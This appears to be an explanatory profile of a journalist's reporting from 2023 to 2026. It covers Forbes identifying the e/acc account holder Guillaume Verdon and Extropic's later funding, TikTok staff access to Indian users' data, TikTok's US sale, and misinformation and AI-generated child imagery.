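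Influence on policy would have come closest to a compelling interest, since laws also apply to people who have never heard of the account. There was little evidence of such influence in 2023. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, mentioned "effective acceleration" in a speech that December, but only to warn against bringing a "move fast and break things" attitude to AI. Nobody seems to have shown that Jezos had changed a law or regulation by then.

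By CoinDesk's standard, Forbes probably should not have named him, though the case was less clear-cut than Solana suggested. The conflict of interest was worth reporting, and Forbes could have described it without the name, for instance by saying that the founder of an AI chip startup ran the account. But few people fit that description, and other reporters might have identified him within days. An editor who thought the conflict important could reasonably have concluded that there was no practical way to report it without revealing his identity.

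Most of the public reaction was hostile to Forbes. Alexander condemned the decision, as did some AI safety writers who thought Verdon's ideas could lead to human extinction. Konrad defended it on X.

### Verdon and Extropic since the article

Verdon immediately acknowledged that he ran the account and began to publicise Extropic. On 4 December, three days after the article, the company announced $14.1 million in seed funding led by Kindred Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023). Extropic must have arranged the investment before the article appeared, because a round with that many backers takes more than three days, but the article may have hastened the announcement. Verdon told Fridman that being named had led him to disclose the company and some of its leadership.

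He also started giving interviews under his own name. The first long one, Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), came out on 8 December and included his co-founder bayeslord, who remained anonymous. The Fridman interview followed three weeks later. Verdon turned down a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel but later debated Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of AI safety.

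His audience seems to have grown as well. Studio Dirt reported that the account had 67,100 followers soon after the article, about a third more than the 50,000 that Verdon and Solana mentioned. So the article did not silence him, though he had feared it might. It may still have made other pseudonymous writers more cautious, which would be much harder to detect.

One critic had predicted that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024, but Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, still used the term when commenting on Donald Trump's victory in that year's presidential election. Other technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation without using the label. Business leaders wanted less regulation long before e/acc existed, so their support for similar policies is weak evidence that the movement persuaded them.

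Ordinary chips are designed to suppress random electrical fluctuations, but Extropic's chips use them to draw random samples from a probability distribution that the programmer chooses. Many AI programs that generate text or images rely on such sampling, and Extropic expects its chips to do it with far less energy than conventional ones. By mid-2026 the company had made two versions of a prototype, the X0, at two factories and was preparing its first production-scale chip, the Z1.

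On 29 July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. The money would help it bring the first groups of Z1 chips online, test them on generative AI and make a later version at an American factory. The letter isn't binding, and payment depends on a final agreement and on technical milestones. Extropic claims energy savings of "orders of magnitude" over the graphics chips that now run most AI, but it had not yet run the planned tests when it made the announcement.

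Extropic was one of seven companies in an $874 million package, according to 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news site relaying a Bloomberg report. In return, the US government would take a minority stake in each company. The arrangement is awkward for Verdon, one of the founders of e/acc, because many of the movement's supporters oppose government intervention in markets. In the company's announcement, he said he was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration". If the agreement goes through, the public will have a better reason to know who he is than it had in 2023, because taxpayers will own part of his company.

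## Data access, misleading content and AI: reporting from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Levine reported in Forbes that employees of TikTok and ByteDance could still look up people in India who had used the app before the country banned it. India had blocked TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in June 2020, after soldiers from the two countries fought on their border. About 150 million Indians had been using TikTok each month, and the companies had kept at least some of the data the app had collected about them.

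### What TikTok staff could look up

One of the internal programs maps social connections. A TikTok employee nicknamed it "NSA-To-Go", after the US agency that spies on foreign communications. According to 91mobiles' *How can TikTok still access Indian users’ data?*, staff could pick any user, even one with a private account, and get a list of that person's closest TikTok contacts, with information identifying them. The companies' data included the region where a user lived, their username, which is often a real name, and how they shared TikTok content with their phone contacts.

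A list like that might show who a politician's friends are, or whom a journalist keeps in touch with, even if no one reads their messages. The employee told Forbes that Indians did not realise "how much of their data is exposed to China right now", DT Next reported.

Anyone with basic access to the companies' internal tools could search the data, according to Candid.Technology (2023). Several Indian outlets, including Business Today (2023), added that ByteDance had more than 110,000 employees worldwide, including some in China and Russia. Not all of them would have had access to these tools, so the figure overstates the known exposure. Candid.Technology also wrote that the companies could still reach the data of nearly 150 million Indians, but that was the size of TikTok's audience before the ban. Forbes had found that Indian profiles still came up in searches, which doesn't show how many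 remained.

Levine's story on Teleperformance had relied on what former moderators remembered. Her evidence was stronger this time because Forbes examined the internal programs as well as interviewing the employee, and a second source independently confirmed that the data was still available. This showed that staff could look people up, but not that anyone had done so for a bad reason. The concern was reasonable, though, because ByteDance had admitted in December 2022 that employees used TikTok data to track journalists, including Emily Baker-White, while trying to find out who was leaking to them.

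TikTok responded that it had "steadfastly complied" with the Indian government's order and was still in full compliance. That may well be true and doesn't contradict Levine's findings, since the order blocked the app and a company can stop serving a country without deleting its old records. India's parliament did not pass a general data protection law until that August.

TikTok also said that all user data was subject to "robust internal policy controls" on access, retention and deletion. The controls on access can't have been very strict if almost anyone with basic access could search for a private user's contacts.

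At the end of May 2023, Forbes also reported that TikTok had stored the tax IDs and social security numbers of thousands of creators and businesses it pays on servers in China, where employees could access them. Bryan Cunningham, a former White House and CIA lawyer, called this "pretty alarming IT security malpractice", according to UC Irvine's *TikTok Creators’ Financial Info, Social Security Numbers Have Been Stored In China* (2023). UC Irvine's summary credits Forbes but doesn't name a reporter, so it does not establish that Levine wrote the story.

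Levine wrote the follow-up, reporting on 1 June that Marco Rubio, the top Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, had committed perjury before Congress. In a post about the article, Levine (2023) linked his request to "recent reporting by Forbes". The story about creators' data most likely prompted it, since it had come out two days before. Chew had told a House committee in March that TikTok stored Americans' data in Virginia and Singapore. To prove perjury, prosecutors would have had to show that he knew this was false, and he could have argued that he meant ordinary users' data, not creators' tax forms. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged him.

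Levine later reported in Forbes that TikTok had mishandled the data of hundreds of top American advertisers. Sensitive business information from companies such as Amazon, Disney and her former employer, The New York Times, had been widely available to ByteDance staff in the United States and China. As with the Indian profiles and the spreadsheet at Teleperformance, too many people had access to too much data.

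### The sale of TikTok and the move to Bloomberg

American politicians wanted ByteDance to give up TikTok largely because they feared that the Chinese government could demand this kind of data. In April 2024 President Joe Biden signed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's US business by January 2025.

Levine reported that prominent free-speech lawyers were quietly contacting creators and small businesses about joining lawsuits against the law. She also pointed out that the law could take down CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, which was almost as popular among Americans as TikTok but attracted far less scrutiny. In September 2024 she asked whether Amazon might want to buy TikTok. Amazon relied on TikTok to reach shoppers on social media, and TikTok relied on Amazon to strengthen its online shopping business.

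The White House said it wanted a sale, not a ban. In one of her first stories on the law, Levine warned that separating TikTok from ByteDance would be so difficult that a ban could become inevitable. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day in January 2025, and President Donald Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing the law.

She was more accurate about the difficulty. ByteDance signed binding agreements only in December 2025, 11 months after the original deadline, according to Bloomberg's *TikTok Says It Signed Agreements for New US Joint Venture* (2025). American investors own a majority of the new company. Its three managing investors are the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. Amazon is not one of them, though it reportedly made a late bid. The separation was still incomplete. Bloomberg's *TikTok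 Seals Deal to Operate in the US After Years of Drama* (2026) reported that the deal transferred only parts of the US operations and that Chew, who still runs TikTok globally, got a seat on the new company's board.

By then Levine had been at Bloomberg for more than a year. Roush (2024), in *Bloomberg taps reporters to cover TikTok and Meta*, printed the staff memo of 17 October 2024 in which Tom Giles, the executive editor for technology, announced that she was joining the social media team to cover TikTok. She was to start on 21 October, a week after her last listed story for Forbes. Giles wrote that her scoops had led to action by the US government, "been cited in lawsuits and prompted internal probes and changes at the company". The lawsuits over TikTok Live support his claims about citations and internal probes, though editors tend to be generous when welcoming a new colleague.

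Listings of her Bloomberg work begin in November 2024 and include stories on TikTok's possible sale, the divest-or-ban law and a bid by Frank McCourt, the billionaire former owner of the Los Angeles Dodgers. The listings show what she covered but little of what she found. There is no good evidence that she wrote either of Bloomberg's reports on the final deal. Although TikTok was her beat, other Bloomberg reporters also covered social media, and she can't be credited with any particular investigation from 2025 or 2026.

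### Fake videos of the Trump shooter

A gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024, and Secret Service agents killed the gunman. Within hours, videos supposedly posted by the gunman were circulating on the biggest social networks. Levine reported on the videos for Forbes the next day. By the time she left Forbes, her story had about 97,000 views, more than five times as many as any other of her ten most recent stories there.

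In one video, probably among those she covered, a man with long blond hair and a blue shirt gave the suspect's name, said that he hated Trump and added, "Guess what? You got the wrong guy!" An X user had made it as a parody, according to the German broadcaster DW. Asiedu noted in *No, this photo is not of Trump rally shooting suspect* that the footage surfaced several hours after officials had confirmed the real suspect's death.

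That timing should have discredited the video. But the man in it claimed that the authorities had shot someone else, so a viewer who already distrusted them could take the official announcement as part of the mistake. People also shared stills of him, without the speech that might have shown he was joking.

The man needed only a camera and a name already in the news, and nobody appears to have found that he used AI. AI did add to the confusion elsewhere. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) found deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI), as well as cruder edits and scams that used AI. Someone altered an Associated Press photograph so that the agents around Trump seemed to be smiling. Some people also dismissed real footage as fake, which is harder to correct because a fact-checker has to prove that something did happen.

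Asiedu was writing for PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta put warnings on posts that its partners rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. PolitiFact gave the images of the blond man its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". The check could limit the images' spread on Meta's platforms, but only after someone had noticed them, investigated and written up the result. X relied mainly on notes that its own users wrote and voted on.

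Other users spread a picture of a YouTuber named Violi, falsely identifying him as the gunman. He told DW he would file a complaint against the X accounts responsible and the news outlets that had repeated the claim.

Levine also found misleading posts about egg donation. On 7 October 2024 she reported that influencers were telling millions of young followers that selling their eggs was easy money, in a country with few rules on egg donation. A week later she reported complaints from founders of fertility companies that TikTok was rejecting their ads for IVF and egg freezing. The founders had a commercial interest in the matter. But if they were right, and some of the influencers were on TikTok, teenagers could see posts promoting egg selling on an app that rejected clinics' ads for egg freezing. TikTok reviews ads before running them, so it can reject an ad far more easily than it can find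 every misleading post.

### AI-generated images of children

Levine's author page at Forbes listed AI among her main subjects, but only three of her confirmed stories are mainly about it: a 2022 article on Loris.ai and two 2024 stories about images of children. None of her confirmed stories examines chatbots or AI companies' safety practices in depth.

Levine reported that AI-generated pictures of children on TikTok and Instagram were attracting people with a sexual interest in minors. According to Digital Watch's *AI-generated child images on social media attract disturbing attention*, the pictures showed girls, some apparently as young as five, in provocative outfits, and most of the people leaving disturbing comments were older men. Levine described the pictures as a grey area. US law prohibits realistic computer-generated images of children in sexually explicit conduct, but usually not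 pictures of clothed children.

That makes the problem different from the one on TikTok Live, where viewers were pressing real girls to perform. An imaginary child has no age to verify and can't be coaxed into doing anything. But the comments under such a picture bring together adults with the same interest, on apps that real children use. TikTok and Instagram could remove the pictures under their own rules whether or not they were illegal, but they would first have to decide which pictures of imaginary children were sexualised and which were innocent.

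In the other story, Levine reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children was receiving increasing reports of AI-generated CSAM, and that leading companies such as OpenAI were beginning to intervene. Reports to the center are the main American measure of the problem, but later events showed that people can badly misread them.

In the first half of 2025, companies sent the center nearly half a million reports on which they had ticked a box marked "Generative AI". At least 78 percent of these involved no AI-generated CSAM, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning the data it used to train AI models. Its software compared the files with a database of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and all of Amazon's reports concerned matches. The images showed real victims and were connected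 with AI only because Amazon had found them in training data.

Amazon's reports came after Levine's article, so they don't show that the increase she described was false. But they make the much larger total for 2025 poor evidence that the increase continued at anything like that rate.
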